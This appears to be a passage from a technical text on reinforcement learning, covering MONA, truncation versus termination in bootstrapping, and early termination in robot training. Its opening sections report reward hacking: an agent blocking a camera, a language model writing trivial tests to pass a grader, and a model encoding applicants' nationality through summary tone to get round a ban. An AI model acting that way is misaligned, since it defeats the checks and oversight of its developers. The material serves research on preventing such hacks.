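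The second box earns another 1, so the hack is better unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so an agent with a long enough horizon should choose the hack whenever it has time to complete it. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent learned to push in a single box, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward or approval.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied the horizon and found that longer horizons made the hack more common. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with very noisy approval, there was a range of horizons at which it usually did the task without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon just to learn the task. In a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe because the hack took more steps.

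Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates for neural-network agents from the researchers' published data. Ordinary training produced 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA produced 0% and 99.9%. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, and MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. Since this agent already knew the hack, MONA does more than stop agents from discovering it.

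### Tests with language models

The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. MONA gave the model no credit for choosing tests that made the function easier to write. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests it was not shown.

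In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

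The ordinarily trained model scored higher than this. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions. Both methods used the same rewards in these experiments, so the difference came from how far back the learning algorithm passed those rewards.

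A one-step horizon gives this protection only if the approval for that step excludes later outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model make the decision and used its score as approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the approval included the reward from the second step.

### What a short horizon costs

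MONA can't find good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which expert players at first took for a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have disapproved, so an agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned the move. The researchers prove that MONA would find the best policy if the approval perfectly matched the future value of each action. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, but ordinary training could still do better.

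MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The developer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people could no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it would probably reduce performance.

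A compromise is to count the rewards from the next few steps in full and rely on approval for everything after them. Lowering γ is a less precise way to shorten the horizon, since at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps later still counts for about 35% of its full value. Neither method guarantees a smooth trade-off between safety and performance. In an example from the MONA paper, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path with more reward over two steps has less over the whole episode. A short-sighted agent could also learn a hack that takes many steps if the preparation happens to earn reward immediately.

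In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, which a developer would not normally have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results came from single runs. Heath acknowledges that the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned very little.

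## Time limits used only for training, and the bootstrapping error

Many training programs have mistakenly recorded a time limit that exists only for training as a real ending. This makes the agent ignore later rewards, an effect that MONA produces on purpose.

Designers put time limits on endless tasks during training because an agent learns little from one long run. A robot that has wandered into a corner may repeat much the same experience for hours, while a reset gives it a new starting position and perhaps new terrain. The robot should still learn to walk as if it would never be interrupted.

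### A false ending

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and never falls. At γ = 0.99 its value is 100 on every step, including the last one before a reset. If the program records the reset as a termination, the rewards it counts from k steps before the cut are worth only

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

This is 39.5 with 50 steps left and only 1 on the last step, although the robot is in the same condition throughout.

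Without a clock, the robot again learns a single number. With one-step updates and a cut every T steps, the average target is 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V, and the estimate settles at

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

The error therefore has the same effect as an extra 1-in-T chance of dying on every step. It makes the largest difference when the limit is short and γ is high:

| Time limit | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
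|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 8.5 | 33.6 | 47.7 |
| 300 steps | 9.7 | 75.2 | 231 |
| 1,000 steps | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500 |
| No limit (true value) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The error can change the agent's choices because it shrinks some values more than others. Suppose a spot beside the start gives a reward of 0.5 per step and another spot, 40 steps away, gives 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the near spot is worth 50 and the far one about 67. With a limit of 50 steps recorded as a termination, the agent collects only 10 rewards at the far spot before the episode ends, so going there seems to be worth 6.4, compared with 19.8 for staying near the start.

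The false ending acts as a hidden reward, as a real fall does. For the upright robot, it is a penalty of 99. If the reward were −1 per step instead, it would be a bonus of 99, and the agent would learn to prefer the states it tends to be in when time runs out.

### The correct rule

Pardo and colleagues propose *partial-episode bootstrapping*, which still uses the estimated value of the last state when an episode is truncated. For one-step updates, this gives the target already described, r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′). Here s′, written `s_next` in the code below, must be the state that the agent's action led to, before any reset. If the robot falls on the same step that time runs out, the step counts as terminated and the target is r.

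PPO and many other algorithms look several steps ahead. They estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went than expected, using a network called the *critic* to supply the expected values. The calculation runs backwards through the recorded steps:

```
ended = terminated or truncated
error = r + γ * (1 - terminated) * V(s_next) - V(s)
advantage = error + γ * λ * (1 - ended) * next_advantage
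```

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the errors on later steps count. The running sum has to stop at every ending, because the next recorded step belongs to a different episode, but only a termination should remove V(s_next).

For the upright robot, a critic that has learned the correct value of 100 gives an error of 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 at the cut. If the programmer uses `ended` in both places, the error is 1 − 100 = −99. With λ = 0.95, the algorithm also lowers the advantage of an action taken 10 steps earlier by about 54, even though nothing went wrong.

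*rl-triton* (2026), which provides fast code for these calculations, also distinguishes truncation from the end of a batch, where the program pauses to update the agent but the episode continues. In both cases, the program needs an estimated value to replace the later rewards it hasn't recorded. But at a truncation, it must supply the value of the old episode's actual last state, because the next value in its records comes from the new episode.

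Algorithms such as SAC keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from each of them many times. The program should store the last state and compute its value later:

```
store (s, a, r, s_next, terminated)

each time the step is used:
    target = r + γ * (1 - terminated) * V(s_next)
```

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain why the replay buffer should store the last state rather than its estimated value. PPO discards each batch after using it, so an estimate made during collection is still reasonably current. An estimate stored in a replay buffer goes out of date as the critic and the policy change. If the critic valued the last state at 5 early in training and values it at 100 now, the stored estimate would still give a target of 5.95 instead of 100.

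Their version of SAC adds up five rewards before it bootstraps. If time runs out on the third step, the target becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s_last)

where s_last is the state just before the reset. If the robot falls on the third step, the final term disappears.

Programmers also make the opposite mistake of bootstrapping past a real ending, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common one-line bug in computing returns. If the critic assigns a made-up value of 95 to a robot lying on the ground, falling over barely lowers the computed return. The textbook suggests checking that the target for every terminal step equals its immediate reward. But this test relies on a single "done" flag. If that flag also covers timeouts, a correct program will fail the test, while one that wrongly ignores future rewards after a timeout will pass.

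### Two goals on a grid

Pardo and colleagues compared the possible ways to handle a time limit, using a small grid with two goals that gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and staying still gave 0. Every episode began in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and explored by acting at random.

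An agent that treated timeouts as terminations and couldn't see the time left learned to head for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. An agent that could see the time left went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed still. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best plan if the three-step limit is only for training.

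The learned values show where the first agent went wrong. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 in all versions. For cells farther away, one step in three was the last of its episode, so the agent counted the future only two-thirds of the time:

V = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × V(next cell)

This gives values of about 31 for a cell two moves from the goal and 20 for a cell three moves away. With bootstrapping at timeouts, the values are 47.5 and 46. Treating timeouts as real endings lowers the value of distant goals so much that the agent can prefer a nearby goal worth 20 to a distant one worth 50.

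The same agent was also wrong for a task with a real three-step deadline. It sometimes incurred the penalty for moving towards a goal it could not reach in time, because the goal's value had spread to cells that were too far away for the steps remaining. So the naive treatment produces a mixture of the endless task and the short one, rather than a correct solution to the short one.

### Short training for an endless task

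The researchers next trained PPO agents on Hopper, the one-legged robot that learned to dive at the end of an episode when it was given the remaining time. The aim was now to keep hopping indefinitely. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. Diving no longer helps under this rule, because the value of the last state includes the fall that would follow.

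In the main comparison, on Hopper and a two-legged walker, training episodes lasted 300 steps and test episodes up to a million. Agents with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, which the researchers also trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. So short episodes were enough for learning to walk, provided the algorithm didn't treat the time limit as a real end to the task.

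They also designed a task with no natural ending. An agent controlled a ball and used it to push a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrived, the agent received a reward of 1 and the target moved to a new random position. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

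The short limit explains why the difference was so large. If most training episodes end soon after the first target, an agent that treats those endings as real gains little by preparing for the second. Bootstrapping gives it credit for leaving the ball and cube in a good position, as in the example of the robot whose charging dock moved after every visit.

### Old endings in the replay buffer

False endings are especially harmful in a replay buffer because they depend on where the agent was when time ran out. As the agent's behaviour changes, it times out in different places, but the buffer still contains the old endings.

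Zhang and Sutton had found that a large replay buffer could seriously harm learning. One of their tests was a grid with a fixed start and goal, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues repeated this test with 30 random seeds. When they treated timeouts as terminations, performance again fell quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at timeouts instead, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

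The step penalty helps explain this. Without discounting, the correct value of a cell is minus the number of steps to the goal, so a value of −1 means the goal is one step away. A false ending also produces a target of −1, wherever the agent is. Each timeout therefore makes an arbitrary cell look adjacent to the goal, and a larger buffer preserves that false information for longer. At least in this task, the time limit caused most of a problem that seemed to come from replay itself.

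### What the error costs walking robots

The best measurement on a realistic task comes from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, resetting a robot when it fell or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). The robots could still learn to walk without bootstrapping at timeouts, but adding it greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground.

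Falls did not cause this problem, because the critic can learn to predict them. It could not predict timeouts, because the robots did not observe how long an episode had lasted. Many earlier programs avoided the problem because they were written on the assumption that episodes never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch, where the algorithm bootstraps anyway. In the set-up that Rudin and colleagues used for their final robots, each robot took only 24 steps between updates, so an episode could span about 40 batches and time out in the middle of one.

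This seems to conflict with the large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which found no apparent benefit from special handling of timeouts on simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps. Rudin and colleagues used a limit of the same length, so a long limit doesn't guarantee that the error is harmless. How often agents reach the limit may matter more. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the limit more often than others. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so they all run to the time limit.

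More recent work mostly includes the correction without measuring it separately. Sabatini and colleagues identified false endings as one of three reasons why SAC had lagged behind PPO when training thousands of robots in parallel. Their corrected version matched or exceeded PPO's rewards on seven legged robots, but they had also changed how the robots explored and how many rewards each target included, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the false endings. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at timeouts as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

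The same mistake can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. If a robot arm completes a task in 60 of 100 attempts, fails for good in 10 and runs out of time in 30, counting every timeout as a failure gives a success rate of 60%. Some of the 30 might have succeeded with more time. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls this *truncation bias*. Its method uses bootstrapping to give some states in timed-out attempts a more optimistic value, instead of assuming they all lead to failure.

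### One flag becomes two

The mistake became common partly because of the software. Gym, the library that OpenAI created and that Gymnasium later replaced, originally returned a single "done" flag after each step. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. Programmers used it in the learning target as well:

r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* now gives this line as an example of what not to write. Gym recorded whether a time limit had ended the episode, but in a separate collection of extra information that many users didn't know about. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN stands for deep Q-network). Only one, for Google's TensorFlow Agents, handled timeouts correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returned a discount factor instead of "done".

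Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the single "done" flag with "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept the change. The developers had considered less disruptive options, such as a special version of "done" that also stored the reason for the ending. They rejected that version because old programs would have kept running with no warning that they were wrong. They had the same objection to returning a discount factor, and also thought that an environment should not determine how a learning algorithm works. The two flags broke old programs, so programmers had to look at the code again.

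It is still easy to put the mistake back. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* suggests, as a simple way to update old programs, merging the flags into

done = terminated or truncated

This is the right test for deciding when to reset the environment. But if the programmer also leaves the old "done" in the learning target, the updated program will run and make the same error as before. The guide then recommends a better version that keeps the flags separate.

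### The state that disappears in the reset

Even a program that uses the right flag can bootstrap from the wrong state. To save time, developers often run many copies of an environment in parallel and let the software reset each copy automatically when its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes the three ways in which Gymnasium can do this:

| Mode | When the environment resets | Where to find the last state |
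|---|---|---|
| Next-step (the default) | On the following call | In the ordinary observation |
| Same-step | Within the same call | In a separate field called "final_obs" |
| Disabled | When the user's program requests it | In the ordinary observation |

In same-step mode, the ordinary observation already shows the start of the next episode. Suppose a robot is stuck in a corner with a value of 60 when time runs out, and the starting position has a value of 80. A program that bootstraps from the ordinary observation uses 80 instead of 60. The robot then learns to overvalue waiting in the corner, because the estimate includes the benefit of a reset that would never happen outside training.

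In next-step mode, the call after an episode ends only resets the environment, so a program that stores it as a normal step will record a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Towers advises leaving these steps out of a replay buffer or masking their errors.

Developers have to rewrite their training code to switch modes, since the modes need different numbers of calls per episode. Same-step mode is the simplest to program for, especially if the developer doesn't bootstrap at timeouts and accepts the resulting error, because the code then doesn't need the last state.

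### What three libraries do

Stable Baselines3, a general-purpose library, now handles time limits correctly by default. Its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, which covers PPO, adds γV(s_last) to the reward when an episode times out. The program can then treat the timeout as an ordinary ending because the reward already includes the future value.

For algorithms with a replay buffer, Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* replaces the observation after the reset with the true last state before storing the step. If a user loads an old buffer that has no setting for timeouts, it keeps the old behaviour. According to Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* page, users can also turn the correction off to reproduce the behaviour of versions before 2.1.0.

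CleanRL took the other approach in an older version of its PPO code that was online in 2024. The file *ppo_continuous_action.py* merged the two flags into "done" and removed the future value in both cases. Its default task was HalfCheetah, where every ending is a timeout, so the code was wrong every time it set the future value to zero. With the default discount factor of 0.99 and HalfCheetah's usual limit of 1,000 steps, the formula above gives an average error of about 9% for an agent with a constant reward.

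A CleanRL user asked the developers whether they had assumed that running out of time counts as failure. That assumption would justify merging the termination and truncation flags, but it would also make the time limit part of the task, so the agent would need to observe how much time remains.

The robotics library RSL-RL grew out of the code that Rudin and colleagues used. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) state in *RSL-RL* that the library's version of PPO handles timeouts properly. The library also requires same-step resets, so the last state needs special attention. When Sabatini and colleagues added SAC to the library in 2026, the environments still gave the algorithm only the state after the reset by default, so they had to change the interface to provide the state before the reset as well.

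### When the error matters little

As with a real deadline that the agent can't observe, the error is small if the discount factor is low or agents seldom reach the limit. At γ = 0.9, for example, a limit of 300 steps lowers the upright robot's value only from 10 to 9.7. But walking robots reach the limit more often as they improve, so the error can grow during training.

Algorithms that learn from complete returns add up the actual rewards and don't bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues note that this stops value from spreading to cells where there is too little time to reach the goal. But these algorithms miss the rewards that would have come after a cut. If the program stops adding up rewards 50 steps after a given state, the upright robot's return from that state is still 39.5 instead of 100.

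Another option is to let episodes run longer than the part used for training, until the missing rewards are too small to matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer. If no reward exceeds r_max and the episode continues for k extra steps, the rewards still missing are worth at most

r_max × γᵏ/(1 − γ)

With rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated error of 1, this requires 22 extra steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. The method doesn't rely on a critic's estimate at the cut, which is useful before the critic has learned anything. But when γ is close to 1, most of the simulation time could go into steps that only complete the returns of earlier ones.

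### When to trust the bootstrapped value

Bootstrapping at a time limit replaces a value of zero, which is known to be wrong, with the critic's estimate, which may also be wrong. If the critic's estimates start near zero, this change makes little difference early in training because the targets are almost the same with or without bootstrapping. The benefit appears as the critic learns what usually happens after states like the last one.

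The critic can learn the value of states where the time limit ends an episode only if the agent sometimes continues from them. Suppose every episode starts in the same place and lasts 50 steps. A state that takes 50 steps to reach then appears only at the end of an episode, so the agent never sees what follows. If the critic guesses 150 for a state worth 100, no later reward will correct the guess. At γ = 0.99, an agent heading for that state would overestimate the value of its starting position by about 30.

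Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore properly. If some episodes begin where others are cut off, the agent can learn about the whole task from short pieces of it. They add that the method also works for other endings imposed from outside. The emergency stops that Pronovost and colleagues marked as truncations are one example.

Letting the agent observe the time left can undermine bootstrapping at timeouts. A state with zero steps left appears only when the time limit ends the episode, so the critic never gets a training target for it, even if starting positions vary. A designer who bootstraps at timeouts should therefore normally leave the time left out of the critic's input.

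An endless task also needs a discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 1, the upright robot's target is always its current estimate plus 1, so the estimate keeps growing as long as training continues.

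## Early termination as a deliberate training device

Designers also end episodes on purpose in tasks that could continue. *Early termination* is a rule that ends a training episode as soon as the agent reaches an unwanted state, such as when a walking robot's torso touches the ground. Without this rule, the robot could struggle on the floor until the time limit.

### Two effects of one cut

Early termination after a fall removes all the reward a simulated character could still have collected on the ground. It also keeps steps spent on the ground out of the training data. Suppose the character acts 30 times a second in 20-second episodes, and early in training it falls after one second. Without early termination, it spends 570 of the episode's 600 steps on the ground. If each episode ends at the fall, the same number of steps covers 20 attempts at staying upright.

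Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) described both effects in *DeepMimic*, where they trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements. They compared the excess of useless data to class imbalance in other kinds of machine learning, where one common type of example takes up much of a network's capacity.

A designer can separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time:

| | Environment resets after the fall | Episode continues after the fall |
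|---|---|---|
| Later reward counts as zero | Early termination | Loss of reward only |
| Later reward keeps its estimated value | Cleaner data only (a truncation) | No early termination |

Suppose the character can earn 0.4 per step by waving its limbs on the floor, which is worth 40 at γ = 0.99. If the fall is treated as a termination, the learning target for the last step is 0.4. If it is treated as a truncation, the target is 0.4 + 0.99 × 40 = 40. The character resets either way, so only the target differs. If it still learns to stay upright with truncation, the cleaner data was enough. If it learns to throw itself on the floor, the loss of future reward was what kept it upright under termination. Pronovost and colleagues made a similar comparison with their emergency stops.

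If a fall truncates every episode, the critic has to estimate the value of lying on the floor without data on what happens next. The same problem arises at any truncation point that the agent never continues past. Letting a small share of episodes continue after a fall would provide some of that data.

### Flips with and without early termination

In DeepMimic, an episode ended when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touched the ground. The imitation reward on each step lay between 0 and 1. Joint angles made up 65% of it, joint speeds 10%, and the positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass the rest. A character can match many of the target joint angles while lying on its back. Without early termination, training could settle on falling over and miming the movement on the ground.

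Peng and colleagues compared four skills, scoring each from 0 to 1 by its share of the possible return:

| Skill | With early termination | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

The researchers switched early termination off for these tests, so it doesn't explain the low scores. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour across repeated runs. The experiment compares opposite corners of the table above, so it can't show how much each effect contributed. The miming suggests that the loss of reward mattered, since a character that earns a fair return on the ground has little reason to risk a backflip.

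That loss discourages falling only if the later rewards would have been positive. *Learning to Locomote* tested this in 2020 on a simulated two-legged walker whose episodes ended when it fell. It kept that rule fixed and compared alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, with ten training runs for each, and left the bonus out of the test scores. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced without ever taking a step.

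### Turning a broken limit into a probability

Ending all later reward at the first mistake works badly when a robot has many limits to respect. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) set more than 60 limits for a four-legged robot called Solo-12, including limits on the torque in each joint and the force of each foot on the ground. An untrained robot breaks some limit on almost every step, so this rule leaves it with no reward to learn from.

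CaT replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a probability of ending, δ. On each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It measures how far the robot exceeds each limit, counting zero if the robot is within it.
2. It divides this excess by a running average of the largest recent excesses for the same limit, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by p, the highest probability of ending that the designer allows for that limit.
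4. It takes the largest of these products as δ.

The learning target then becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

In CaT, the robot keeps moving after a violation, and the algorithm only scales down the reward as if the episode had ended with probability δ, much as White's discounts did. CaT therefore belongs in the top right corner of the table of effects, where the agent loses reward but its experience continues.

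For example, the torque limit on Solo-12's joints is 3 newton metres. Suppose a joint applies 3.6, the largest recent excess averages 2.4 and p is 0.2. The excess of 0.6 is a quarter of 2.4, so δ is 0.05. If r = 1, V(s′) = 100 and γ = 0.99, the target falls from 100 to 95. A robot that did this on every step would lose far more, because the reductions compound:

0.95/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 16

As the robot improves, the running average shrinks. Once it reaches 0.6, the same excess gives δ = 0.2 and a target of 80, so small violations are penalized more heavily later in training.

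Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for the limits on foot forces and on knee or body collisions. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot explore more freely at the start.

In simulation on flat ground, the all-or-nothing rule and a version of CaT with p = 1 for every limit both produced a total reward of 0. CaT itself averaged 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. N-P3O, a more complicated algorithm for learning under constraints, averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The two failed versions differed from CaT only in how they converted violations into lost reward, so this loss can be too harsh even when the robot is free to continue.

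The researchers then moved the trained policies to the real robot, which used external cameras to map the terrain around it. The robot had to climb stairs from the front and from the side, cross a slope, and get onto a platform about as high as its body. Four separately trained policies attempted each obstacle ten times. They succeeded in 79% of attempts on average and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

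Another version treated following the commanded speed as one more limit instead of rewarding it. It succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the sideways stairs, where the success rate rose from 42.5% to 85%. The robot trained with a speed reward often would not walk over them, much like the satellite that hovered outside its dock because approaching risked termination.

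CaT assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise breaking a limit could be a gain.

### Tolerances that tighten during training

Another way to soften early termination is to start with a loose rule and tighten it during training. This is useful in *motion tracking*, where a humanoid robot learns to copy a recorded human movement and the episode ends if the robot strays too far from the recording.

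In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tightened the rule for ending episodes as they trained the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to copy athletes' jumps and celebrations. They first ended an episode only when the robot was 1.5 metres away from the reference motion, then gradually reduced this limit to 0.3 metres. They explain that a robot learning to jump often fails early in training and learns to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for landing badly. Their reward function also included a termination penalty with a weight of −200.

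Suppose the recorded jump raises the body by half a metre. A robot that stays on the ground is well within the initial tolerance, so it can miss the jump and keep practising its balance. Under the final tolerance, staying on the ground ends the episode partway through the recorded jump. By this stage of training the robot can balance, and it has to leave the ground to collect the rewards that follow.

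Gao and colleagues describe the schedule as one of several choices crucial for stable training. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) adopted it for a robot that follows written instructions, with the same starting tolerance of 1.5 metres and the same penalty weight.

Other systems learn difficult movements with fixed termination thresholds. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) ended an episode when the height or tilt of the robot's main body, or the height of a hand or foot, differed too much from the recording. Sideways drift did not end the episode, so a robot pushed half a metre to one side could carry on. The same type of humanoid learned cartwheels, sprints and jumps with a full turn in the air.

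In the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), an episode ends if the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist differs from the reference by more than 0.25, presumably in metres, or if the pelvis is more than 0.25 from its reference position. It also ends if the direction of gravity, measured from the robot's body, differs from the reference by more than 0.8, which is about 47 degrees if the directions are unit vectors. These systems differ in many other ways, so their results don't show whether tightening the threshold works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

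### Ending a rollout where the model is unreliable

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without acting in the real environment. One approach is to train a model of the environment on this record, then train the agent inside the model. These imagined episodes, or *rollouts*, can be inaccurate where the record has little data. The model may mistakenly predict high rewards there, and the agent will learn to seek them out.

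*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ended rollouts where its learned models were likely to be unreliable. It trained four models on the same data and stopped a rollout if any two models' predictions of an action's result differed by more than a set threshold.

Bootstrapping after the stop would defeat its purpose, because the agent would learn from a guess about a state that the model can't predict reliably. In the theoretical version of MOReL, the agent instead enters an absorbing state that gives a reward of −κ on every step forever. The main theorem sets κ to the largest possible absolute reward, so no real future can have a lower return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, entering this state has a value of −100. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model is, apart from small errors, no higher than its value in the real environment.

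In their experiments, they instead cut the rollout and gave a single negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the data minus an offset, and searched over offsets from 30 to 200. If the lowest reward is −1 and the offset is 50, stopping gives −51. An agent facing an endless run of −1 rewards, with a return of −100, would therefore gain by entering the unknown, although it would not under the theoretical rule.

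*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absorbing state that gives zero reward. This keeps the agent out of unknown regions only if the rewards it would otherwise receive are positive.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained agents in a model without the stopping rule. These agents did fairly well at first, but their performance on three of four simulated robots could drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests they had begun to exploit the model's errors. Agents trained with the rule improved almost steadily.

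### Stopping episodes that are going badly

In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) end episodes early when the agent hasn't failed but is unlikely to gain much by continuing. An agent in a maze, for instance, may stay for most of an episode in a dead end it already knows. Their method, LEAST (from "learn to stop"), resets the agent so that it can use those steps elsewhere.

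LEAST keeps the critic's value estimates from recent episodes and finds the median for each step number. The simplest rule would stop an episode whenever its current estimate fell below the median for that step. But about half of recent episodes are below the median at any given step, and some of them may be teaching the agent something new. LEAST therefore adjusts the threshold according to how much the critic still has to learn. If the median is positive, the threshold is

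median value × (typical learning signal / current learning signal)

where the learning signal is large when the critic's estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the median at step 50 is 80 and the current estimate is 70. If the learning signal is at its typical level, the threshold is 80 and the episode stops. If the signal is twice as large, the threshold falls to 40 and the episode continues.

An agent may return to the same dead end after a reset because its policy hasn't changed. LEAST adds more randomness to the agent's actions when early stops are frequent.

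The method improved three standard algorithms on four simulated robot tasks. It also helped an algorithm that learns from images master one task about 30% sooner. However, scores varied more between runs, and the method needs a fairly long history of episodes to set its thresholds. On the four-legged Ant, the average score was 6,836 when the method started with 250 past episodes and 4,718 when it started with 50.

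LEAST appears to treat its stops as truncations. The published algorithm stores each step without a termination flag, so the learning target keeps the estimated value of the last state. The stop then affects only which data the agent collects, as in the bottom-left cell of the table of effects.

Treating these stops as truncations seems right, because the stopping rule depends on the critic's estimates. If a stop counted as a termination, a state with an estimated value of 70 would lose all its future reward. That would lower the estimates for the states leading to it, which could trigger more stops. Even with truncations, an estimate that is too low may stay too low, because the agent keeps leaving before it can discover the mistake. The adjustment to the learning signal reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

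### States the agent never reaches

An agent can't learn the later parts of a task if its episodes keep ending in the earlier parts. If a robot has a 90% chance of getting through each second of a dance, it gets through the first minute in only about 0.2% of attempts.

The usual remedy is to start episodes in many different states. Peng and colleagues started each one at a random point in the recorded movement, so a character could practise landing a backflip before it had learned to take off. Without random starts, the backflip's score fell only from 0.791 to 0.730, even though the character had learned just a small backward hop and never turned over in the air.

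Liao and colleagues choose starting points according to where the robot fails. They divide a recording into one-second pieces and start more often from pieces with a high failure rate. They also give extra weight to the seconds just before a failure, since the mistake that caused it probably happened earlier. They spread some starts evenly across the recording so that the robot doesn't forget the easy parts. Without this method, the robot couldn't complete three long recordings even after 30,000 rounds of training, failing at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance. With it, the robot completed all three in simulation within 8,000 to 10,000 rounds. *MimicX* (2026) uses a narrower range of starting states, taken from the 40 steps on either side of the first termination in a test run.

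Early termination during testing can hide a policy's failure to track the later parts of a movement. A policy that always fails after five seconds gets its tracking score only from the easy opening of each movement. *HIGenNTO* (2026) therefore records each failure but lets the robot continue to the end of the movement.

### No practice at recovery

An agent that resets after every stumble gets little practice at recovering from one. *Learning to Locomote* gives indirect evidence that a policy can perform poorly in states it hasn't practised. A two-legged walker trained from nearly the same starting position in every episode scored 2,459 from that position, but only 644 when its starting joint angles varied over 30% of their range. A walker trained with these varied starts scored 2,359 on them.

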